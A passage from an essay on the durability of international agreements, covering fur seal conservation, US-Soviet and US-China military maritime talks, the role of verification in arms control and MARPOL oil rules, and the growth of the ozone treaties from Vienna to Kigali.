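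The coming war may not fully explain why the convention ended. Grew pointed out that Japan had been complaining for many years that the seals had become plentiful and were harming its fishing industry. He thought Japan might be retaliating because the United States had ended their trade treaty, or hoping for large profits. But he doubted that the profits would be large, because American import rules would probably keep the skins out of the American market.

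The convention's success had therefore weakened it. In 1911 a breakdown would have ended the herd, and perhaps the whole trade. Once there were well over a million seals, Japan could expect years of good hunting after a breakdown, and its fishermen were losing more by leaving the seals alone. The approach of war also gave Japan less reason to value future shares from an American herd, but its complaint predated the war.

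The other countries kept protecting the seals, under an American-Canadian agreement of 1942 and separate Soviet measures, and Japan did the same after its peace treaty. In 1957 all four governments signed the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which again banned hunting at sea and set up a joint commission. The earlier convention was demanding, but it worked for almost thirty years because it paid the countries that gave up the most out of the gains it produced.

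### What ritual could add

Besides its direct benefits, a regular exchange or meeting might help an agreement by giving officials contacts, so that an officer with a complaint knows whom to call and has some idea how that person will react. The evidence for this is mostly testimony from people who attended the meetings, who tend to think them worthwhile.

A fixed date also helps a meeting continue by default. A meeting held only when both governments want one stops as soon as either loses interest, but to stop one held every May, someone has to cancel it, give reasons and take responsibility. In 1980 the Pentagon considered delaying the yearly naval review with the Soviets but decided against it. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did delay the review, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany, but it took place that November, six months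 late. India and Pakistan also exchange lists of nuclear sites on a fixed date, so a government that failed to send its list would make the quarrel plain.

Regular meetings can also let governments raise complaints in private. The historian David Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023, describes how American naval staff stamped papers for the Cold War reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". At one review in the mid-1980s, according to an American diplomat who was present, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. An admiral could hardly have said this in public. In the model any cheating ends the agreement for good, whereas a private review lets one side object to a breach and the other correct it, without either having to choose between ignoring the breach and leaving the agreement.

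Agreements also survive better when the two sides meet or exchange information more often, because a cheat has less time to profit. Suppose the two fishing states inspect each other's fleets every six months instead of once a year. A state that puts a weight of 0.4 on next year puts a weight of about 0.63 on the next half-year, since 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.4. The fleet agreement needs a weight of only 0.5, so it would now survive the crisis, as long as each state could respond to cheating within six months.

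None of this works if one side doesn't mind losing the meetings, since a fixed date then gives it a convenient occasion to protest.

### The American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It took its yearly private talks from the American-Soviet naval agreement of 1972 but left out that agreement's detailed rules and ship-to-ship signals. The American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the American National Defense University, add that the Americans wanted the talks to cover procedures for keeping ships and aircraft apart, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

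Three years later, in April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft off Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Military contacts largely stopped for more than a year, in part because Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted them, so the United States, like China, has withheld contacts after a quarrel. In 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the American survey ship USNS Impeccable 75 miles south of Hainan, and a crewman on one of them used a grappling hook, apparently trying to snag the sonar equipment the American ship was towing.

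The two governments kept adding channels. In February 2008, after years of American requests, they agreed on the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two defence ministries, and they added video in 2015. In November 2014 the defence ministers signed non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters at sea. These were close to the American-Soviet rules and included a promise not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or radars. The two sides added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), by a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University and a doctoral student at Princeton, traces how these and other channels have fared in crises.

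| Crisis | What the Americans tried | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang does not take the call for several days |
| 2001: aircraft collide off Hainan | The American ambassador calls the foreign ministry | Answer after 12 hours |
| 2016: Chinese crew seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages asking for its return | Acknowledged, then ignored |
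| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the election | General Mark Milley uses the telephone link | Milley gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022: the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary uses the telephone link | China refuses the call |

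On 5 August 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taiwan, China announced eight countermeasures. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists the cancellation of three sets of military talks, including the maritime ones, but does not mention the telephone link or the 2014 rules. China therefore kept the telephone link and, on paper, the rules, but it gave up the meetings at which officers reviewed the rules and didn't answer when Americans called.

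The maritime talks resumed in 2024 after Xi promised President Biden at their November 2023 summit to reopen military channels. The two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 for the year's second working group and the annual session. They reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). An expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation and friction. The talks are going well, but both the 2024 resumption and the 2026 meeting depended on an understanding between the leaders. The Chinese military's account, China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), says the meeting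 was meant to carry out what the two heads of state had agreed.

### Why China cancelled meetings that the Soviets kept

The American and Soviet navies kept up their reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, while China cancelled its maritime talks over a visit to Taiwan. Both sets of meetings cost little and were held regularly, so low cost and regularity cannot explain the difference.

Winkler offers two reasons. The first is that both governments used to keep complaints about unsafe flying between themselves, but officials now release video of it, and a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad piloting that the public has seen. The second is that the 1972 agreement was between two states, while the 1998 one is between two defence ministries, and in the Chinese system one ministry's signature apparently doesn't commit the rest of the government. He therefore proposes a new agreement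 between the two states. The argument about publicity is plausible, although it applies better to the quality of the talks than to whether they take place. The argument about rank is weaker, because the telephone link between the two presidents had the highest standing of all and Jiang still left Clinton waiting for days.

Redden and Saunders give more weight to interests. They think the Soviet Union agreed mainly because it feared escalation, whereas Chinese leaders regarded that risk as small and manageable. Soviet spy ships and bombers also operated off the American coasts and around American fleets, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ships were off the Soviet Union, so both sides gained from rules that made such missions safer. In 2012 China could not run comparable missions. Most encounters took place off its own coast, in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea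 out to 200 nautical miles where a coastal state controls fishing and mining. The United States regards military surveillance there as lawful and routine, but China considers it illegal and hostile.

A rule that makes surveillance safer mostly benefits the side that does more of it. Redden and Saunders describe Chinese crews' risky manoeuvres as a deliberate way to make American missions more dangerous and so less frequent. They quote a Chinese officer who said that he and his colleagues cared about their people's safety, "but we care about national security more". The Soviet navy would have wanted to keep a rule against dangerous passes anyway, much as it would a common signal, but for the Chinese navy the rule meant giving up a way to reduce American missions.

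The same study predicted that Chinese interests would change within 10 to 15 years, as the navy grew and sailed further from home. That period is nearly over, and Chinese warships and survey vessels now operate in many distant waters, including off Alaska. The regular meetings since 2024 are consistent with that prediction, but they could also have happened simply because the two leaders wanted better relations. Only another serious dispute over Taiwan would show which explanation is better.

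This account also explains why the maritime talks were an obvious thing to cancel. They took little effort to hold, which should have protected them, but if China also gained little from them, it lost little by stopping. A calm meeting with American officers that August could also have looked like acceptance of Pelosi's visit. In the model, a government in that position has an R barely above its P and a T that has just risen. If R is 2, P is 1.9 and T is 3, it needs a d of about 0.91 to go on meeting.

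In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose AI talks modelled on the maritime ones. They similarly write that such dialogues last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see value in them. The maritime talks in 2022 were regular and narrow, so value to both sides is probably the condition that matters most.

### The Chinese view

Freeman and McFarland report that many in Beijing compare hotlines and codes of conduct to "seatbelts for speeders". On this view the danger comes from American ships and aircraft near China, and making their operations safer encourages more of them. Beijing wants to remove what it sees as the cause, Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and its core interests, above all Taiwan. Chinese officials and scholars therefore do not generally think they are failing to use a useful tool. Cancelling a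 safety meeting after the Speaker's visit is consistent with this view, because Beijing believes the visit worsened the underlying dispute, which the meeting would not have addressed.

Other arguments concern power. Hu Bo of Peking University says that China is less free to be open than the Soviet Union was, because the Soviet Union was the military equal of the United States and China is not. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that China values secrecy and puts building up its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others. Chinese military writers have also treated crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain bargaining power, so a Chinese commander may not want a quick telephone call to calm things down. Much of this comes through American authors, who may have chosen the Chinese writers whose views best explain the unanswered calls.

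There are also practical reasons why China can take days to answer. Information in the Chinese system flows mainly downwards, and a lower official who spoke to the Americans on his own initiative could face charges of foreign influence, so nobody answers until the leadership has decided on a position. The successful call of 2020 fits this account in one respect. The Americans made the call, and Milley was offering reassurance when China feared an attack, so taking it was in China's interest.

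Centralisation can't be the whole explanation. In *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*, Yu (2022), a professor at Peking University, points out that the Soviet Union also made its decisions at the top and liked to settle principles between leaders before turning to practical matters. He considers the 1972 naval agreement an encouraging example for China and attributes it to the thaw in relations, the skill of the senior officers and a shared interest in avoiding collisions, but he doubts that the Americans and Chinese could easily reproduce those conditions. His account persuasively explains why the agreement came about. However, the thaw was over by 1980 and the naval reviews continued, so the shared interest must have done more than the thaw to keep them going.

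If Beijing expects good political relations to come before military contacts, it makes sense that it cuts the contacts when relations are bad and restores them to show that relations have improved. Freeman and McFarland find that China has repeatedly agreed to new channels after a crisis, including the presidential telephone link of 1998, which followed a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. Ritual helped the maritime talks resume in 2024, because the two militaries could return to an existing agreement and a familiar format without negotiating them again. It had not kept the talks going in 2022, which is the benefit its supporters usually describe.

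Some of the remedies that Freeman and McFarland discuss are designed for the Chinese system. One, proposed by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, is a hotline that carries only text, as the first one between Washington and Moscow did. Junior officers could acknowledge a message without replying, so the sender would know it had arrived while the leadership decided what to answer. Freeman and McFarland also recommend low-profile meetings between designated officials, which have a precedent. From the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit to Beijing in 1971, American and Chinese diplomats held regular talks even though neither government recognised the other. The talks were reportedly often little more than shouting matches, and they attracted little attention. The two countries had no embassies in each other's capitals and few other ways to communicate, so a government that walked out would have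 lost its own means of reaching the other.

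## Does the absence of verification help an agreement last?

The American-Soviet naval agreement, the launch notices and the Indian and Pakistani nuclear lists have lasted for decades without inspectors. New START had inspectors, and Russia suspended it partly because it no longer wanted Americans at its bomber bases. Agreements can lack inspectors for very different reasons, so these cases don't by themselves show that rivals should leave verification out.

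Sometimes they would add nothing, because each side sees the other's conduct for itself, as with close passes at sea and missile launches.

Sometimes neither side has much reason to cheat, as with common signals between ships or a hotline.

States can gain by breaking other promises in secret. A state that hides a stock of banned weapons, for example, has an advantage until someone finds the stock.

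### Why rivals refuse inspections

Two rivals that both build up their arms often end up no safer than before and much poorer, so both would gain from an agreement to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such agreements are rare because the inspections that could ease fears of secret cheating also reveal other things. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

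In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while a rival watches it. An agreement without inspections deters the first state from cheating if

d × [a + q(1 − a)] × S ≥ d × a × W − k

Here a is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and q is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for complying, which is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught and punished, k is the yearly cost of the work, and d, as before, is the weight on next year's gains. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, since the rival withdraws it if the work succeeds or is detected. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

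Suppose that S is 4, W is 12, k is 0.2 and d is 0.95. If a year's work has a 10 percent chance of producing the weapon, the agreement holds as long as the rival has at least about a 16 percent chance of detecting the work. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the rival needs a 78 percent chance of detection. Satellites and spies might give the rival a 16 percent chance but rarely a 78 percent chance.

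Inspections raise q. If they revealed only whether a government was complying, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting the weapon. But if they reveal too much else, the inspecting government may do better by attacking, or by building weapons designed to exploit what it has learned. The government that would be inspected foresees this and refuses. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

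They predict an agreement without inspections where each side's own intelligence is good enough to check compliance. Where it isn't, they predict an agreement with inspections if inspectors would learn few other secrets, and otherwise they expect no agreement. These conditions are hardest to meet for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for secretive states that keep them at military sites. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on turning it into bombs, because the material is made at a few large plants, while the bombs could be made at any of many bases.

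### How well the theory fits

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Armies and air forces were much harder to count, because conscripts could return to the ranks and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers. France therefore wanted inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspections could have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

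Even so, Japan secretly violated the naval limits. Espionage was good at detecting an extra ship but poor at detecting extra tonnage in a permitted one. British officials considered small excesses unimportant, so these violations can fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, but their account makes the treaty sound easier to check than it was.

Iraq is their most striking case. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The office in charge of hiding the weapons also handled his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a programme. Thorough inspections therefore had to cover the people and places that kept him alive. Meanwhile, the CIA was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had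 placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at those sites. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

It is less certain that better inspections would have prevented the war. Some scholars argue that no inspection could prove that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that American teams did establish this after the invasion, but those teams had the support of an occupying army.

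Their Cold War evidence comes from comparing talks that failed with similar talks that succeeded. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze the number of nuclear missiles and bombers failed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar freeze in SALT I, because by then each could count the other's launchers by satellite without needing permission.

The theory is better at explaining why states sign agreements than why they keep them, but it suggests one way that an inspected agreement can break down. Inspections that were tolerable in peacetime become dangerous when the inspecting country starts helping an enemy bomb the inspected sites. Putin made this complaint about New START in 2023.

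Other researchers put politics before technical obstacles. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that a system of checks matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Vaynman's later book links agreements between enemies to domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### The Geneva Protocol

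The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using poison gas and germ weapons in war, but not making or storing them. Many states joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. The protocol has no inspectors, but a gas attack leaves casualties and witnesses, so a government can rarely break the rule unnoticed.

During the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held large stocks of gas but did not use it on a large scale against each other on the battlefield. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, so fear of retaliation probably restrained the armies more than the protocol did. The ban on gas as a weapon of war also did not protect the millions of people, most of them Jews, whom Germany murdered with gas in extermination camps.

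Governments broke the rule mainly when the other side could not reply in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran from 1983 to 1988. United Nations investigators confirmed the Iraqi attacks in 1984, but several governments went on supporting Iraq because they did not want Iran to win.

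More inspections would have done little to stop these attacks, since the rest of the world already knew about them and did not punish them severely enough. The protocol is still in force. None of the governments that broke it had to leave, and staying in placed no burden on them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the protocol and banned developing, making and storing germ weapons. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria looks much the same whether it is making vaccines or weapons, so satellites are of little use for checking compliance. Yet the convention has no inspections. Negotiators could leave them out partly because the United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, after deciding it did not need them, and so thought it had little to lose if others cheated.

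The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to develop weapons under the cover of pharmaceutical research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

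The United States challenged this story in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, but couldn't prove its case. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The full scale of the programme emerged only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Britain, the United States and Russia then agreed to visit one another's sites, but Russia kept its military laboratories closed and the visits soon stopped.

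In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. Wasil and colleagues also attribute the refusal to concern about proprietary information. Both objections fit the trade-off, because checks limited enough to protect the laboratories would have been too weak to reassure anyone.

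The convention still had no inspections in 2026. Its members set up a working group in December 2022 to consider verification, among other subjects, but the group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI to verify compliance.

This case is the strongest support for the idea that agreements last longer without verification. The convention survived a huge violation because for years nobody could prove it, and by the time the proof arrived the Soviet Union was collapsing. But during those years the convention did not do what its members had joined it for. It is also unclear whether the lack of inspections is why it lasted, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections and survived Syria's violations.

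### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The missiles were mobile, so satellites could easily lose track of them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either.

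The two sides settled on something narrower. Each could keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, and could visit listed sites at short notice. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. The inspectors could do this without seeing the design of the permitted missile. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI systems offer no comparable physical measurement.

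By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. Inspections continued until May 2001, when the treaty's thirteen-year inspection period ended, although the treaty itself had no end date.

The dispute that ended the treaty began later. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a land-based cruise missile with a banned range, and eventually identified the missile as the 9M729. American officials said the tests had begun in 2008. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Romania. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign diplomats and journalists a launcher and a missile container. The United States declined to attend because nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at it parked. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

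A treaty with some of the most intrusive inspections ever agreed therefore lasted 31 years, and broke down 18 years after the inspections had stopped. This gives little support to the idea that inspections shorten an agreement's life, but it doesn't prove that continued inspections would have saved the treaty. An American team at the gate of a ballistic missile plant would not have seen a cruise missile made at another factory. The United States also had a second reason to leave, because China was not a party and had built many missiles of the banned kind. American forces tested a missile of that kind 16 days after the withdrawal.

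The suspected cheating also damaged other agreements. Linton Brooks, a former American arms negotiator, wrote that it had "poisoned the political well". In *The End of Arms Control?* (2020), he warned that Washington might expect Russia to violate New START too once that became convenient, even though Russia had so far complied. Russians could doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it.

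### Oil pollution at sea

Weapons treaties differ in so many ways that the effect of verification is hard to isolate. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell found a cleaner comparison in the rules on oil tankers, where the same countries adopted one rule that was hard to check and another that was easy.

After delivering its cargo, a tanker traditionally filled some of its tanks with seawater for balance and washed out the others. The captain then pumped the oily water overboard before reaching the next port. About 0.4 percent of the cargo stayed stuck to the tanks, or some 400 tons on an average voyage. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

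MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, sets three limits on oil discharges. Within 50 miles of land, a discharge must leave no visible oil on the water. Farther out, a tanker may release no more than 60 litres per mile. On any one voyage, it may release no more than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. A tanker that dumped all its leftover oil would release about sixty times the voyage limit.

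In principle, authorities could detect every kind of breach. Aircraft could spot slicks near the coast, and inspectors at a loading port could assume that a tanker arriving with clean tanks had dumped its oil. In practice, a captain could discharge at night and far from land, and a pilot who saw a slick could not tell whether the ship had discharged 60 litres a mile or 100. For discharges beyond the coastal zone, prosecution was up to the country where the ship was registered, which often had little interest in prosecuting. Oil-exporting countries also had little reason to delay their customers' ships over pollution on other countries' beaches.

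MARPOL also requires equipment that inspectors can look for in any port. Segregated ballast tanks keep seawater away from the cargo, so the water never becomes oily. Crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of water, and the crew can then unload that oil with the cargo.

Based on cost alone, one would expect better compliance with the discharge limits than with the equipment rules. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no return for the owner. Staying within the discharge limits could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, but the oil usually belonged to the company hiring the ship, so an independent shipowner had less reason to save it. The shipping countries mostly opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to head off an American demand for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

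Captains widely ignored the discharge limits. Oil companies' own surveys in the 1970s found that their tankers released more than the limit on average, and that independent tankers released far more. The equipment rules had a very different record:

| When the tanker was built | Equipment required | Share with the equipment in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated tanks or crude oil washing | 94% |
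| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated tanks | 98% |
| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules, since both sets covered the same countries over the same years and gave shipowners strong reasons to cheat. An owner who wanted a ship without the equipment needed a builder to leave it out and an insurer to overlook it. Port states could detain the ship, and each day of detention cost the owner money, whereas a court case over a slick might end in a small fine or nothing. The equipment rules also used inspections that ports and shipping registers already carried out.

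The equipment figures show what ships carried, not how much oil reached the sea, although a tanker with separate ballast tanks has little oily ballast to discharge. Ships also have other oily waste, and in 2003 the OECD estimated that illegal routine discharges released more than eight times as much oil each year as the Exxon Valdez spilled when it ran aground off Alaska in 1989. Mitchell cautions in a later article, *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, that one treaty may do better than another because it addresses an easier problem. The tanker comparison largely avoids this difficulty, but comparisons of weapons treaties rarely do.

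The discharge limits are still in force alongside the equipment rules. Governments did not abandon the limits when compliance was poor, and some responded by demanding a rule they could check. Checking a tanker's tanks reveals no military secrets, so governments did not face the trade-off between verification and secrecy that defeats so many arms agreements.

### What leaving out verification buys, and what it costs

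Leaving out inspections saves some money. The Biological Weapons Convention has had a support office of three or four people for most of the past two decades, while the organisation that inspects chemical plants employs about 500. But even a staff of 500 costs very little compared with an arms race. The larger benefits are secrecy, since neither side has to open its bases, and speed, since negotiators can skip what is often the hardest part of the talks.

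Without verification, the parties also have one less thing to quarrel about. Russia, for example, complained about New START inspections. But the INF dispute arose when there were no inspections, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle it. Without inspectors, the parties avoid arguments about access but may have worse ones about cheating.

Governments can keep such an agreement alive by avoiding those arguments. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is often reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The institute thinks this may prolong an agreement while damaging American security. The United States publicly accused Russia six years after the first suspected tests of the Russian missile. That delay is consistent with the complaint, though the United States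 may also have needed time to be sure of its evidence.

The main drawback of going without verification is that the parties can't safely agree to much. In the model that Coe and Vaynman use, a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. Deeper limits therefore need better checks. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because they were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspections.

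Leaving out verification does little harm to agreements whose parties can see each other's conduct or have no reason to cheat, and it probably helps by making them easier to sign. These agreements would probably last with or without it. When a party can profit from cheating in secret, leaving out verification may still help the agreement stay in force, but the other parties can't tell whether the agreement is working.

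## Do small first agreements grow into larger ones?

Supporters of modest agreements argue that a shallow one can deepen once the parties have worked together for a while. Environmental diplomats apply this idea through the *framework convention*, a treaty that sets up meetings and principles first and leaves binding limits to later treaties, called protocols. Governments used one for air pollution in Europe in 1979, for the ozone layer in 1985 and for climate change in 1992, and some writers now want one for AI. The ozone convention led to the near-elimination of a class of chemicals, but the climate convention led to binding limits that governments later gave up.

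### Ozone: from Vienna to Kigali

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Treaty talks began in 1981 but stalled over what to limit, with each side proposing the rule that would cost it least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted everyone else to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on factory capacity, since its own producers were not yet using all of theirs.

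The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left that dispute open. It calls for cooperation on monitoring, research and data exchange but does not oblige any country to use less of the harmful chemicals, according to the history in IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), a record of that year's ozone talks. It also set up regular meetings and a procedure for adding protocols. The delegates asked for the talks on CFCs to continue, aiming for a protocol in 1987, so the protocol had a target date before the convention was in force.

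Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the ozone layer that opened over Antarctica every spring. Its cause was still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the measurements that settled it came out a few weeks later. The protocol covered only five CFCs and three halons, which are fire-extinguishing gases. Developed countries had to freeze their use of the CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries could wait ten years. Megumi Seki, who runs the treaty's secretariat, described the approach as "start and strengthen" in Mongabay's *Ever evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021).

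| Year | Agreement | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research, shared data and regular meetings, but no limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A 50 percent cut in five CFCs and a freeze on three halons |
| 1990 | London changes | An end to CFCs by 2000, controls on more chemicals, a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | CFC deadline moved up to 1996, controls on the first CFC substitutes, a procedure for countries that fall short |
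| 1997 | Montreal changes | Licences for imports and exports |
| 1999 | Beijing changes | Tighter controls on the first substitutes |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cuts of 80 to 85 percent in HFCs, a later group of substitutes |

The Montreal Protocol started small and has grown more than most treaties. Its parties have now phased out 99.5 percent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

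### What let the ozone treaty grow

The Montreal Protocol grew partly because of its legal rules. An amendment, which adds new chemicals or duties, binds only the countries that ratify it, but an adjustment, which speeds up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, binds every party automatically. A government that had accepted a 50 percent cut in CFCs in 1987 could therefore be committed to a complete phase-out without another vote in its parliament.

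The parties also had to review their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The panels included engineers from industry, who could say which uses of a chemical had a substitute and what the substitute cost. The panels still follow this cycle, and the next scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

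Those reviews led to cuts because firms developed substitutes for CFCs. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. It was developing replacements, and a company that sells a more expensive replacement gains when governments ban the cheap original. Firms found substitutes faster than they had expected, so each tightening of the schedule cost less than its opponents had predicted.

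The treaty also discouraged countries from staying out by barring members from trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with non-members. The more members such a treaty has, the more trade an outsider stands to lose. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 5 and brings it 2 in benefits, and that staying out costs it 1 in lost trade for every ten members. With 20 members, joining is worth 2 plus 2, which is less than 5, so the country stays out. With 40 members, joining is worth 2 plus 4, so it joins. Above 30 members, joining is worth more than it costs, and each new member strengthens the case for the next. Barrett has argued that the trade rules worked in this way and turned ozone protection into something close to a coordination game. Because nearly every country joined, members rarely had to cut off trade with an outsider, so the size of the effect is hard to measure.

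China and India refused to join the 1987 Montreal Protocol until the other parties offered financial help. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years.

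Apart from these features, the United States had its own reason to want strong controls. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains it in an essay on the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, which AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* excerpts. American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the country more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country made cuts. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, therefore had no reason to cheat, and it could press others to join without having to trust them.

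This weakens the case that Vienna caused Montreal. The ozone hole and the American calculation might have produced a treaty in 1987 even without the convention. Vienna probably saved some time, though nobody can say how much, since the delegates already had a forum, a legal text to attach the protocol to and two more years of shared research.

### Kigali and the limits of the treaty

The clearest sign that the ozone treaty itself helped is that its members later used it to control hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer. HFCs replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 the world's use of them was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. Seven years of talks led to the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, so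 a treaty that phases out production suited them better than the climate treaties, which deal with emissions. Birmpili (2018), who headed the secretariat at the time, gives more credit to trust among the delegations and to a flexible founding treaty.

By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol had ratified its Kigali Amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, although no American president has asked it to approve the Paris Agreement on climate. The chemical industry supported the amendment because American companies made the newer substitutes.

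Countries have not always complied with the ozone treaty. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although every country had reported that it no longer made the gas. Air measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell. The treaty has no inspectors, but monitoring stations can detect large-scale cheating from far away, which few arms agreements can match. The stations can't always identify who is responsible. Measured emissions of one HFC exceed the estimates based on countries' reports by roughly 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes, and in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on how to run new stations that would help explain the gap.

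### Air pollution in Europe

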